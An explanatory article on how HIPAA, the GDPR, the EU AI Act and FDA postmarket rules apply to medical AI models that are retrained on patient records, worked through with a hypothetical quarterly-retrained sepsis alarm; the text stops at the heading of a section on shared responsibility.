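# Continuously learning medical AI under HIPAA, the GDPR and FDA postmarket rules

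## What continuous learning means in a medical device, and which laws apply

A medical AI model is a program that estimates something about a patient, such as the chance of a disease, from data like scans, blood tests or heart rate. Its maker trains it on the records of past patients, which sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Some makers later retrain their models on the records of patients the models have been used on, and a model could in principle do this by itself. Both are loosely called "continuous learning". In the United States and the European Union, privacy law governs the patient records used to train such a model, and medical device law governs the trained model. These laws were developed for simpler cases, namely datasets with a stated purpose and devices that are finished when they leave the factory.

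### Locked and adaptive models

The usual definitions come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The FDA's April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defined a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result whenever it receives the same input. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same blood pressure and lactate level can produce one risk score in March and another in June. The agency split adaptation into two stages. The algorithm first "learns", for instance from new cases in its training database, and the "update" comes when the new version goes into use. The length of the interval between these stages matters because that is when someone can test the new version before it reaches a patient.

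Scheduled retraining leaves plenty of time to check each update before release. The maker retrains the model on newer records every few months, or after a fall in accuracy, then tests the result and releases it as a new version. Such a model is locked between releases but adaptive over its life. Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, changed in this way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data was not used in the retraining.

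Automatic online learning leaves almost no time between changing a model and using it on the next patient, because the model adjusts its parameters as each case or small batch of cases arrives. The changed model can still be tested, but software has to run the tests and decide whether to release it. *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* (Gilbert, 2021) argues that existing device rules cause minor problems for models that makers retrain occasionally and major ones for models that learn in or near real time. A full regulatory reassessment generally takes many months, so it is feasible for yearly updates but not for nightly ones.

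A maker or a hospital can also adjust a model to one site, by refitting it on local patients' data or changing its alarm threshold. In 2019, the FDA mentioned tuning a device to the local population or even to a specific physician's preferences. A device with a single name and authorization may then behave differently in every hospital that uses it.

Generative AI systems, which write text or produce images, can change without retraining. A developer may rewrite the prompt (the model's standing instructions), edit the documents that the system looks up before it answers, or switch to a new release of the base model, the general-purpose model underlying the product, which often belongs to an outside supplier. A new prompt or document can alter the advice that a doctor reads without changing any of the model's parameters. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of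 Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, include both kinds of change among 48 techniques for modifying a trained model, and add that whether a particular use of a technique counts as a reportable device change is a separate legal question. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* points out that the locked/adaptive distinction fits such systems badly because an outside source of knowledge can change while the model stays the same. In August the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative devices and asked for comments on how to assess them before and after sale.

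### Why makers update, and what can go wrong

The main reason to update a model is drift, which means that patients, data or clinical practice change over time and an unchanged model becomes less accurate. For example, a hospital may open a cancer ward and start admitting people with weaker immune systems. A laboratory may replace an analyser with one that reads slightly higher. New billing rules may change which patients hospitals record as having sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors may begin to order a certain blood test earlier, so an order is no longer a sign that they are very worried.

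These cases are of two types, and the type affects what a maker can do about them. In covariate shift, as Afdideh and colleagues explain, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same, as when more elderly patients arrive. Software can often detect this from the inputs alone. In concept drift, the relation itself changes, so the same vital signs now imply a different risk. To correct for this, a maker usually needs new cases with known outcomes, which are expensive.

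A locked model can remain in use years after its training data were collected. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of a common electronic health record system, was built on data from 405,000 patient encounters between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. An outside evaluation in 2021 found that it identified the onset of sepsis poorly. Gilbert cited this as a reason to update models periodically based on their performance in use. The evaluation does not establish that drift caused the poor performance, since the model may have been weak from the start.

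A model that learns from new data can lose abilities it had before, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. A sepsis model retrained on data from a winter full of influenza may get better at telling influenza from sepsis but worse at spotting sepsis after surgery, while its average score hardly changes. FDA scientists have studied this effect by simulating changes in patient population. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) found that a model could learn the new population and keep what it knew of the old one when the change was gradual. A rapid change forced a trade-off between the two, and that is when a hospital most wants an update.

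Retraining on all the old and new records reduces forgetting, but the maker must then keep the old records, often for years, which raises a question of privacy law.

### One update from start to finish

A hypothetical model that warns of sepsis has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80 of every 100 patients who have the condition. Its maker retrains it every quarter, and hospitals in the United States and the EU use it. Each hospital has 10,000 admissions a year, of which 300 (3%) involve sepsis. The model flags 240 of these and misses 60. In one quarter, a hospital supplies data from 2,500 admissions but only 75 sepsis cases, of which the model flags 60 and misses 15. If an update lowered sensitivity to 76%, the model would miss three more cases at that hospital each quarter, too few for anyone on the ward to notice.

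Every quarter the update goes through the same loop:

1. The maker collects the quarter's records from the hospitals, including vital signs, laboratory results and what became of each patient.
2. Clinicians, or a fixed rule, label each admission as sepsis or not. No single test settles the matter, and doctors who treat a patient early because of an alarm change what the record later shows.
3. The maker retrains the model on the labelled records, with or without the older ones.
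4. It tests the new version on records that it kept out of the training and compares the result with the version in use.
5. It works out whether the change needs a regulator's permission and, if so, applies and waits.
6. It deploys the new version, everywhere at once or hospital by hospital, and tells the users what has changed.
7. It monitors how the new version performs on real patients.
8. It corrects what has gone wrong, by a repair or a return to the previous version, and the findings go into the next quarter's work.

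If step 5 takes six months, the version that finally reaches the wards is two quarters behind the data.

The invented figures are close to those of a real product. In May 2026 the company Bayesian Health announced FDA clearance for a sepsis monitor. The announcement, Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, puts the prevalence of sepsis in acute care at 2 to 4% and cites a sensitivity of 82% from a study of 764,707 patient encounters, 17,538 of them with sepsis. "Continuous" here means that the software monitors every hospitalized patient around the clock, whereas other cleared sepsis tools are used once a clinician suspects the disease. A locked model can monitor patients this way for years without any change to its parameters, so the clearance doesn't show whether the FDA would accept a model that learns continuously.

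### Four bodies of law

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) protects health data only when certain organizations hold it. Its privacy rules bind health insurers, most healthcare providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and the contractors of all three, which the law calls business associates. An AI vendor that handles records for a hospital is a business associate. Identifiable health data that any of these organizations holds is protected health information (PHI). Heart-rate data held by a fitness-app company usually falls outside HIPAA, because the company is not one of these organizations. HIPAA also stops applying to data once it has been de-identified to the law's standard.

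The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, binds hospitals, universities and app companies alike when they process data about identifiable people within its territorial scope. It classes health data as special category data and prohibits processing it unless a listed exception applies. A maker that retrains a model on EU patients' records therefore needs both an ordinary legal basis and one of these exceptions.

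FDA device law regulates products, including software meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. It excludes administrative software, electronic patient records, and some decision-support tools whose reasoning a clinician can check independently (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). Devices fall into Class I (low risk), II (moderate) or III (high). Many Class I devices and some Class II devices need no premarket review. For the rest, there are three main routes to market. A 510(k) notification, the usual route for AI, must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. A De Novo request is for a low- or moderate-risk device with no such predecessor. Premarket approval (PMA) is for Class III devices and requires clinical evidence. On each route, the FDA judges the device at one point in time and expects it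 to stay largely the same afterwards.

EU law also regulates the product, under two statutes. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires a conformity assessment before sale. For all but the lowest-risk devices, this assessment involves a notified body, a private organization designated by an EU state. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI systems, including many medical devices. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* finds no explicit provision in current device rules for approving or monitoring algorithms that keep learning after deployment. The AI Act does address them, but its test for when a change requires a new assessment has no direct equivalent in the MDR, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the paperwork and cost of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to sell a static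 model.

For the sepsis model, privacy law mainly affects data collection, labelling and retraining, while device law mainly affects testing, authorization and deployment. Both apply to monitoring, because checking the model on real patients means using their data again. A maker can have the right to use patient records but lack permission to release the model it trained on them, or have permission to release the model but lack the right to use the records.

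### How the FDA posed the problem in 2019

The 2019 discussion paper started from a problem in the FDA's rules. Under its guidance on software changes, a maker had to file a new submission when a modification significantly affected a device's performance, changed its intended use or altered the algorithm in a major way. Retraining is meant to change performance, so a successful update was likely to require a new review, and a device that improved every week might need one every week. The FDA conceded that its traditional approach "was not designed for adaptive AI/ML technologies".

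The paper sorted modifications by what they change. Some change only performance, such as retraining that makes software better at detecting suspicious breast lesions on the same kind of mammogram. Others change the inputs, as when a program learns to read CT scans from another manufacturer's machine. The most serious change the intended use, for example from adults to children, or from an aid to diagnosis to a definitive diagnosis. Quarterly retraining of the sepsis model would normally count as a performance change, but the stakes are still high. One of the agency's hypothetical devices, a similar intensive-care alarm that detects patients becoming unstable, would be at the third of the paper's four risk levels.

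The FDA proposed to review a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for changes that a maker can foresee, then let the maker carry out updates within that plan. Under the proposal, a plan for software that tracks the healing of scars could not extend to diagnosing melanoma from the same kind of skin image. The agency warned that it might need new powers to fully implement the scheme, and in 2022 Congress wrote PCCPs into the device statute.

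### How many devices learn in use

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices grew from 1,451 to 1,614 entries in a year, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports the same total as of the September 4, 2026 update, with radiology accounting for 76%. The agency's news log, *CDRH New* (2026), confirms an update on that day but not the total. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, still put the number at over 1,600 in December. None of the listed devices used generative AI as of September.

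There seems to be no count of the devices that learn automatically in use, but the number is probably very small and may be zero. When the discussion paper came out, the law firm Hogan Lovells (2019) noted that the FDA had not yet authorized a fully adaptive or continuously learning algorithm. Little seems to have changed since. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing adaptive medical AI, describes marketed devices as "generally locked" after authorization, and *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynecologic cancer, finds that most deployed medical AI is effectively locked. The law also allows planned retraining under a PCCP, but most makers of AI devices do not use one, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, May 2026).

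## Retraining on patient records under HIPAA

The sepsis model's quarterly loop begins with the records of 2,500 admissions at each hospital. The vendor already handles these patients' data because its software scores them around the clock, which HIPAA allows as part of treatment. Retraining is a second use of the same records, and HIPAA has no category for it. The law firm Jones Walker notes in Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025) that AI does not change the traditional rules on permitted uses of protected health information (PHI). Hospitals and vendors therefore have to fit retraining into categories that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote for other purposes, mostly between 2000 and 2013.

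### Quality improvement or research

Section 164.506 of the federal health regulations lets a hospital use PHI for its own "health care operations" without patients' permission. eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions* includes quality assessment and improvement among these operations, provided that obtaining generalizable knowledge is not the primary purpose of any resulting studies. The same section defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Retraining therefore needs neither patients' permission nor an ethics board's approval if it counts as quality improvement. For research on identifiable records, section 164.508 requires each patient's signed authorization unless a board waives it.

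Whether retraining counts as quality improvement or research depends on its purpose. A hospital is improving its own care if it retrains a sepsis model because the model missed 15 of last quarter's 75 cases, and then uses the new version on its own wards. If it runs the same code on the same records to publish a paper on how sepsis models perform over time, it is doing research. HHS wanted HIPAA's definition of research to match the one in the Common Rule, the federal ethics rule for research on people, according to its replies to public comments, which Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reprints. Under Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 12-1*, which applies the Common Rule's definition, a quality project needs no ethics approval if its organizers did not design it to produce generalizable knowledge, even if the findings later prove useful elsewhere. When HHS issued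 the Privacy Rule in 2000, it advised hospitals to document any change of purpose partway through a project.

Retraining is harder to classify as research or hospital operations when a vendor pools records from 40 hospitals and sells the retrained model to another. The regulation is about knowledge meant for use beyond the institution, and a commercial model comes much closer to that than a model built for a single ward. Both models may "generalize" in the engineering sense, which only means that they work on patients they have not seen. The vendor could argue that it is developing a product rather than doing research, but it would then be ineligible for a waiver of patient authorization, which a board can grant only for research. Product development that is neither research nor part of the hospital's operations needs every patient's signed authorization, unless another exception applies.

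Getting signed authorization from patients is rarely practical here. A patient in septic shock cannot sign a form, and if only survivors sign later, the model never learns from the patients who died. Section 164.512(i) lets an ethics or privacy board waive authorization if the risk to privacy is minimal and the research could not practicably go ahead without both the waiver and the PHI. The researchers also need a plan to destroy identifiers at the earliest opportunity, unless they have a health or research reason to keep them. Unlike an ordinary study, quarterly retraining has no end date, and the vendor wants to keep old records to limit forgetting. A board could accept this as a research reason, but it would then be approving indefinite storage.

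Ethics review is a separate requirement. The Common Rule mainly covers federally funded research, and its last revision exempted much secondary use of records that HIPAA already regulates. The FDA has its own ethics rules for clinical investigations, which can apply when a manufacturer tests a new version to support a marketing submission.

### What the vendor may do with the records

A business associate's rights over PHI come from its contract with the hospital. Under section 164.504(e) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), that contract may not authorize a use of PHI that would break the Privacy Rule if the hospital did it. The two exceptions are the business associate's own "proper management and administration" and data aggregation.

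Retraining one hospital's copy of the sepsis model for that hospital fits easily, because the hospital could do it alone. Data aggregation also lets a vendor combine PHI from several clients for analyses that relate to those clients' operations. A comparison of the alarm's sensitivity across 40 hospitals clearly qualifies. A model trained on their pooled data and returned to the same 40 hospitals arguably does too, since each gets a better tool for its own patients. The definition doesn't clearly cover giving that model to a hospital that joins later and contributed no data.

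Lawyers can read the rule in two ways when the vendor wants to improve the product it sells to all its customers. On the permissive reading, keeping a product accurate is part of managing a software business. Section 164.504(e)(4) also lets a contract permit the vendor to use PHI as needed to meet its legal responsibilities, and a device maker must by law investigate complaints and correct faults. The hospital that supplied the records also gets the improved version, so the work can count as a service to it.

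On the strict reading, "management and administration" means running the company, for example its accounts and audits, while developing products for other customers is the vendor's own purpose. If improving a product for sale counted as administration, almost any profitable use of PHI would count too. HHS's *Business Associates* supports the strict reading, explaining that hospitals may share PHI with a vendor to get help with their own functions, but not for the vendor's independent purposes.

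The strict reading fits the text better when the new version goes to outside customers, while the permissive reading is most persuasive when retraining repairs a fault in the version that the contributing hospital uses. The vendor often cannot separate these two cases, because every customer uses the same parameters. In federated learning, each hospital trains on its own records and sends the vendor only the changes in parameters. This avoids moving the records but does not settle whose purpose the training serves.

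Lawyers at Parker Poe advise in MedCity News' *The AI Tension in Healthcare* that the contract should expressly define any use of PHI for model improvement, not treat it as incidental to the service. The advice is sound, but on the strict reading such a clause is not enough, because a hospital cannot give its vendor a right that the hospital lacks. Many hospitals will soon have a reason to reopen these contracts, because HHS published a final rule amending the Privacy Rule on November 19, 2026. The rule takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Hospitals must comply 180 days later, with extra time to revise qualifying vendor contracts, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026). The rule mainly covers patients' access to their records and the coordination of care.

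HHS also asked the public in December 2025 how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care. In its reply, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, urged HHS to work on protecting patients and their data instead of deregulating (EPIC, 2026).

### De-identified data and later outcomes

A vendor can avoid the dispute over whether it may use patient records for its own purposes by training on de-identified data, which HIPAA does not regulate. HIPAA treats creating such data as part of the hospital's operations. The vendor may de-identify the records itself only if its contract allows it, because HHS treats de-identification as a use of protected health information.

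Section 164.514 allows two methods for de-identifying patient records. Safe harbor requires the removal of 18 kinds of identifier, and the hospital must not know of any way the remaining data could identify a patient. The identifiers include names, record numbers, device serial numbers, most places smaller than a state, exact ages above 89, and every part of a date except the year. Expert determination requires a person with suitable statistical knowledge to find that the risk of identification is very small and to document the analysis.

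Safe harbor works badly for a model that needs to keep up with change. The vendor can keep intervals, such as the six hours between admission and a lactate test, so the model can still learn how sepsis develops, but the vendor can't keep the month. If sensitivity fell in June after a laboratory replaced its analyser, the drop would be hidden among the year's other cases in a dataset marked only "2026". On a strict reading, even "second quarter" is too precise, so delivering data every quarter would itself reveal a forbidden date. Sex, race and ages up to 89 can stay, but patients aged 90 or over, who have a high risk of sepsis, must be put in a single group. Small districts must also be removed, which makes it harder to check whether the model serves a poor neighbourhood worse than a rich one.

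Outcomes cause a different problem because they arrive late. The vendor receives a patient's vital signs today, but the final diagnosis may come days later and a death after discharge may come weeks later. Linking these records requires a code that stays with the patient. The regulation allows one if it isn't derived from information about the patient and the hospital keeps the key to itself. A scrambled medical record number, which software engineers commonly use to link datasets, fails this test under safe harbor. The hospital therefore has to match the records every quarter, or the vendor has to match them as a business associate, using identifiable data, and de-identify them afterwards. If the outcome is death within 90 days, the record of a patient admitted in late March isn't complete until late June. A correction to the chart in August would require matching the records again.

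Expert determination can let a dataset keep months and districts, but the expert judges a particular dataset, a particular recipient and the other information available at the time. A continuous flow of data changes all of these. After three years the vendor may hold five admissions for one patient, and that sequence may be unique even though no single admission is. Obituaries, leaked databases and better matching software also make people easier to identify. The regulation sets no expiry date for a determination, but HHS acknowledges the problem in its 2012 guidance and notes that some experts issue time-limited certificates. For the sepsis model, someone would have to repeat the analysis on a schedule and whenever the vendor adds a new kind of data, such as doctors' notes.

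A "limited data set" is a compromise between these methods. It leaves out names and other direct identifiers but can include towns, postcodes and full dates, which solves the problem of the missing month. Because it is still PHI, hospitals may share it only for research, public health or operations, under a data use agreement. In November 2025, Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, which called for HHS to issue guidance on when limited data sets are appropriate and national standards on de-identification, according to JD Supra's *Senator Cassidy Introduces Sweeping Health Privacy Bill*.

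### The exception for makers of FDA-regulated products

HIPAA also lets device makers receive identifiable data without authorization or a business associate contract. myctrl.tools' *§ 164.512(b)(1)(iii)* reproduces the opening of the provision, under which a hospital may disclose PHI to a company responsible for an FDA-regulated product for activities "related to the quality, safety or effectiveness" of that product. The provision then lists the purposes, which are collecting reports of harm and defects, tracking products, carrying out recalls and repairs, and postmarketing surveillance. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations* reprints a passage from HHS's explanation of the original rule that gives similar examples.

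Monitoring the sepsis model falls well within this exception. The hospital can send the maker the 15 cases the model missed, the 60 it caught and a sample of false alarms, so that the maker can calculate whether performance has changed. The exception covers only products under the FDA's jurisdiction, so a decision-support tool that Congress has excluded from device law does not qualify, even if it does much the same job.

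It is less clear whether the maker may also retrain on these records, but the regulation's text gives some support. Retraining after a fall in sensitivity is an activity related to effectiveness. The regulation lists repairs among its purposes, and the word "include" before the list shows that other purposes can qualify. It would also be odd to let a maker learn from patient records that its alarm misses sepsis after surgery but forbid it to use those records to fix the alarm.

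On the other hand, the provision sits among the public health exceptions, and every purpose it lists concerns a product already in use. It refers to "such" product, meaning the one the company is responsible for now. If a change is large enough to need its own FDA authorization, the maker is arguably building a new product. The exception therefore probably covers retraining that corrects a documented fault in the current version. It is a weak basis for retraining every quarter whether or not there is a fault, and a weaker one for extending an adult model to children. HHS does not appear to have ruled on any of these cases.

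Companies that receive PHI only through this exception are not business associates, so HIPAA does not bind them once they have the data. The rule limits the purposes for which the hospital may disclose the records. After that, the maker is bound by consumer protection law, state privacy law and its agreement with the hospital. The sepsis vendor holds live data as the hospital's contractor and may also receive some of the same records as a manufacturer, so it would need to keep the two sets apart to show which rules apply to each copy.

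Under section 164.528, patients can also ask for a list of certain disclosures of their PHI. The list covers disclosures under this exception but not those for health care operations. A hospital that sent the maker all 2,500 records every quarter would have to log 10,000 entries a year.

### How much data, and at what price

Even when a purpose is lawful, section 164.502(b) requires reasonable efforts to limit PHI to the minimum necessary for it. This rule applies to operations and to the FDA exception, but not to disclosures for treatment or those that a patient has authorized. It is easier to apply to a billing clerk, who needs a known set of fields, than to a developer, who often cannot say in advance which of several hundred laboratory values will help to predict sepsis and may find out only by training on all of them. Chambers describes the duty as using only the PHI "strictly necessary",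 which is more demanding than the regulation's wording. A defensible approach would be to test many fields on a sample, then collect only the useful ones each quarter, though this could exclude a field that would later help to explain drift.

Congress may force HHS to be more specific. In July 2026, a Senate committee voted 22 to 0 to approve a rewritten version of Cassidy's bill, which is not law. The U.S. Senate's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2026) shows that the committee reported the bill on August 4. Under the new text, quoted in *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, a post by the health data company Sahha, HHS would have one year to issue regulations on how the minimum necessary rule applies to information used to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" a model. "Modify" would cover updates. The original bill asked only for non-binding guidance, and a summary from the Senate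 HELP Committee still describes the bill that way.

HIPAA also bans the sale of PHI without an authorization that tells the patient about the payment. HHS counts in-kind benefits as payment, so a vendor that cuts its licence fee in return for training records may be buying PHI. One exception covers research if the hospital charges only what it costs to prepare and send the data. Disclosures for public health, including those to device makers under the FDA exception, do not count as sales.

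The best-known case on such an exchange is *Dinerstein v. Google*. The University of Chicago Medical Center gave Google records of adult patients' visits between 2010 and 2016 for research on predicting hospital patients' outcomes. The records had no names but kept dates of service and free-text notes. In return, the university got a perpetual licence to use the resulting models for its own non-commercial research. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued in 2019, arguing that Google could identify patients by matching the dates with location data from their phones. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, so he relied mainly on contract and other state law claims.

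The district court treated the licence as a plausible form of payment for PHI, but it dismissed the case in 2020, in part because Dinerstein had not shown an economic loss. In 2023 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal on a different ground, that he lacked standing because he did not allege that Google had identified him or tried to. The appeal therefore did not decide whether a hospital sells PHI when it trades records for a trained model. The case suggests that patients will struggle to challenge such deals in federal court unless someone misuses the data, which leaves enforcement mostly to HHS and state attorneys general.

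### Whether a trained model contains PHI

HIPAA protects identifiable health information (PHI) in any form or medium. If someone can extract a patient's record from a model's parameters, there is a good argument that the model itself contains PHI. A vendor would then disclose PHI each time it installed the model at another hospital. It would also have to return or destroy the model, if feasible, when its contract ended, because section 164.504(e) requires this for all PHI a vendor still holds. EU regulators have their own test for whether a model is personal data.

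The risk that a model retains patient records depends on its type. A simple sepsis score with a hundred parameters, fitted to hundreds of thousands of admissions, is too small to store individual records. Some older methods, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, keep the training cases and compare each new patient with them. Large neural networks lie between these extremes, and researchers have to test each one.

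Image generators have given some of the clearest evidence of memorization. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar and colleagues (2025) trained generators on several sets of medical scans. They classed about 37% of the training data as memorized and about 69% of the generated images as copies of a real patient's image. A copied scan does not name anyone, so it is PHI only if somebody could link it to a person. Still, these results undermine developers' frequent claim that synthetic images are a private substitute for real ones.

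Text models have produced more mixed results. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on intensive-care notes and then tried to recover which patient had which condition. Simple attacks mostly failed. The model was small by current standards and was not built to write text, so the finding is weak evidence that today's generative systems would resist such attacks.

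*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni et al., 2025) presents tests for large models trained on coded health records, which are closer to the sepsis alarm. In these tests, leakage grew with the amount an attacker already knew about the patient. This matters for the legal question because the people who know most about a patient, such as relatives, employers and insurers, may also have the strongest reasons to look. The tests also try to separate memorization from good prediction, because a model that guesses diabetes from a list of diabetes drugs has revealed nothing about its training data.

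Vendors should test each new version before release by trying to identify patients from it, and should keep the results. A single test at launch is not enough because every retraining adds records from new patients, and those with rare conditions are the easiest to recognize.

### The Security Rule proposal

HIPAA's Security Rule, which covers electronic PHI, has no specific provisions on AI. HHS proposed a major revision on January 6, 2025. According to Chambers, it would require organizations that use AI tools to include them in their risk analysis, scan their systems for vulnerabilities at least every six months and run a simulated attack at least once a year. In the explanatory text, HHS also said that HIPAA protects electronic PHI in training data and prediction models when a covered organization or its contractor maintains it for functions the law covers. HHS thus accepts that a model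 can contain PHI, but it gives no test for when one does.

As of December 2026, this revision is still a proposal. HHS had planned to finish it in May 2026, but in July it moved the project to its list of long-term actions, with a projected date of July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that such dates are estimates and that the existing rule stays in force. That rule already requires a risk analysis of all electronic PHI, so a hospital that sends records to a vendor for retraining has to assess the risk now.

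## Retraining on patient records under the GDPR

The sepsis vendor's European customers supply the same kind of quarterly records as its American ones. Under the GDPR, anything the hospital or the vendor does with these records, including copying, labelling and training, is "processing" and needs a legal justification. Unlike HIPAA, the GDPR also covers a manufacturer that receives records only to monitor its device. Retraining usually doesn't need consent, but the other justifications depend on national law and on stating a purpose in advance.

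### A lawful basis and an exception for health data

The hospital and the vendor each need one of the six lawful bases in Article 6 and one of the ten exceptions in Article 9 to the ban on processing health data.

Article 6 is easier to satisfy than Article 9. A public hospital can usually rely on the public task that national law gives it, and a private vendor on its "legitimate interests". In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, explained how legitimate interests apply to AI. The vendor's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, the vendor must need the data to pursue it, and patients' interests must not override it. Regulators also consider what patients could reasonably expect, which depends partly on what they were told, such as whether an admission leaflet explained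 that the hospital uses records to improve its alarms. However, the opinion does not cover special category data, as Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* points out, so it does not help with Article 9.

Explicit consent is the best-known exception in Article 9, but for sepsis patients it is as impractical as signed authorization under HIPAA. Patients can also withdraw consent at any time, so the vendor would have to check who still consents before every quarterly retraining run.

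The exception for care, Article 9(2)(h), covers diagnosis, treatment and the management of health services. It clearly allows the alarm to score patients, and arguably allows a hospital to refit the alarm for its own wards, much as HIPAA's category of health care operations does. It is poorly suited to refitting a product that the vendor sells elsewhere.

Article 9(2)(i) is closer to what the vendor does. It allows processing in the public interest to ensure high standards of quality and safety of medical devices, if EU or national law provides for it. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires makers to collect data on a device's performance throughout its life and to use them for purposes that include identifying ways to improve it. This strongly supports monitoring the alarm and gives some support for retraining it. But the MDR does not mention retraining, and its few privacy provisions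 may not amount to the "suitable and specific measures" that Article 9 requires.

The research exception, Article 9(2)(j), also requires a basis in EU or national law, plus safeguards such as replacing names with codes. In April 2026 the Board adopted draft guidelines that list six indicative factors for what counts as scientific research (EDPB, 2026). A project that meets all six can be presumed to qualify. Otherwise, the organization has to justify calling it research. Stephenson Harwood's *The European Data Protection Board Releases New Guidelines* (2026) notes that research for profit can qualify but internal marketing analytics cannot. Developing the first sepsis model, with a written protocol and published results, would probably qualify. The fourteenth quarterly refresh, using the same code and with results that only the vendor sees, looks more like maintenance.

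Article 9(4) lets each country add conditions for health data. Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024, for example, lets hospitals reuse their own patients' data for quality assurance and research without consent, but generally forbids them to share the data with third parties under that permission. A German hospital could therefore retrain the alarm for its own use more easily than it could give a vendor the records for the vendor's own product. The Board's draft does not settle these national differences, because it leaves out national research law and the specific rules on health data, according to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB guidelines on the use of personal data in scientific research* (2026).

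### Stating a purpose for a model that keeps learning

Under Article 5(1)(b), an organization may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not then use the data in a way incompatible with those purposes. The hospital collected its records to treat patients, so retraining is a further use.

The GDPR presumes that further use for scientific research is compatible with the original purpose. A factsheet from EDPB (2026) confirms that this holds even when the original purpose had nothing to do with research, although the researcher still needs a valid legal basis and safeguards. HIPAA is stricter and requires authorization or a waiver for such research. National law may also require ethics approval. Cuatrecasas' *Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research* explains that if a project shifts towards commercial uses, as a vendor's might, the organization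 must assess compatibility and may need a new legal basis.

That assessment, under Article 6(4), considers the link between the two purposes, the context in which the hospital collected the data, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for patients, and the safeguards. Retraining the alarm for the wards that supplied the records meets these criteria fairly well, because the new purpose is close to the old one, few patients would be surprised, and the hospital can replace names with codes. The sensitivity of the data counts against it. Selling the new version to other hospitals weakens the link with the patients' own care. Using the records to build a different product, such as a tool that predicts the cost of a hospital stay for insurers, would probably fail the assessment.

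An open-ended plan to keep learning is hard to state as a "specified" purpose. In 2013 the Article 29 Working Party, the Board's predecessor, gave "future research" and "improving users' experience" as examples of purposes that are usually too vague without more detail. "Improving our models" is vague in the same way, because a patient cannot tell which models will use the data or what those models will do.

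A narrower purpose can still cover years of updates. The hospital could state that it will retrain the sepsis alarm every quarter, on the same inputs, to keep its sensitivity in adult inpatients at 80% or more. That is specific enough for patients to understand and regulators to check. If the vendor later wants to extend the alarm to children or predict kidney failure, it has to assess compatibility again and normally tell patients before it starts. The GDPR does not let developers collect data first and choose a purpose afterwards, even though they often discover what data are good for only by training on them.

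### How much data, and for how long

The GDPR limits organizations to the personal data they need for their purpose, which raises the same problem for developers as HIPAA's minimum necessary rule. Organizations also may not keep data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. Research is again an exception, and researchers may store data for longer if they have suitable safeguards.

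Storage limits make catastrophic forgetting harder to avoid. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) points out that a maker cannot count on still having all its earlier training data when it retrains. The paper describes a compromise called rehearsal, in which the maker keeps a subset of old cases and mixes them into later training. Our hypothetical hospital could keep all 300 of a year's sepsis cases and a tenth of its 9,700 other admissions, for a total of 1,270 records instead of 10,000. However, the sickest patients' records would then stay in storage the longest. A patient may also ask for erasure, which is a separate problem once a model has learned from the record.

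Article 35 requires an impact assessment before large-scale processing of health data, and the organization must review it when the risk changes. Quarterly retraining on the same kind of records may not change the risk. Adding doctors' notes or switching to a larger network that memorizes more probably would. One assessment can therefore cover repeated retraining if it lists the changes that would require a review. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the organization must consult the national regulator, which has eight weeks to respond and can extend that by six. With the extension, the next quarter's records could arrive before the regulator responds.

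### Who is responsible when hospital and vendor both benefit

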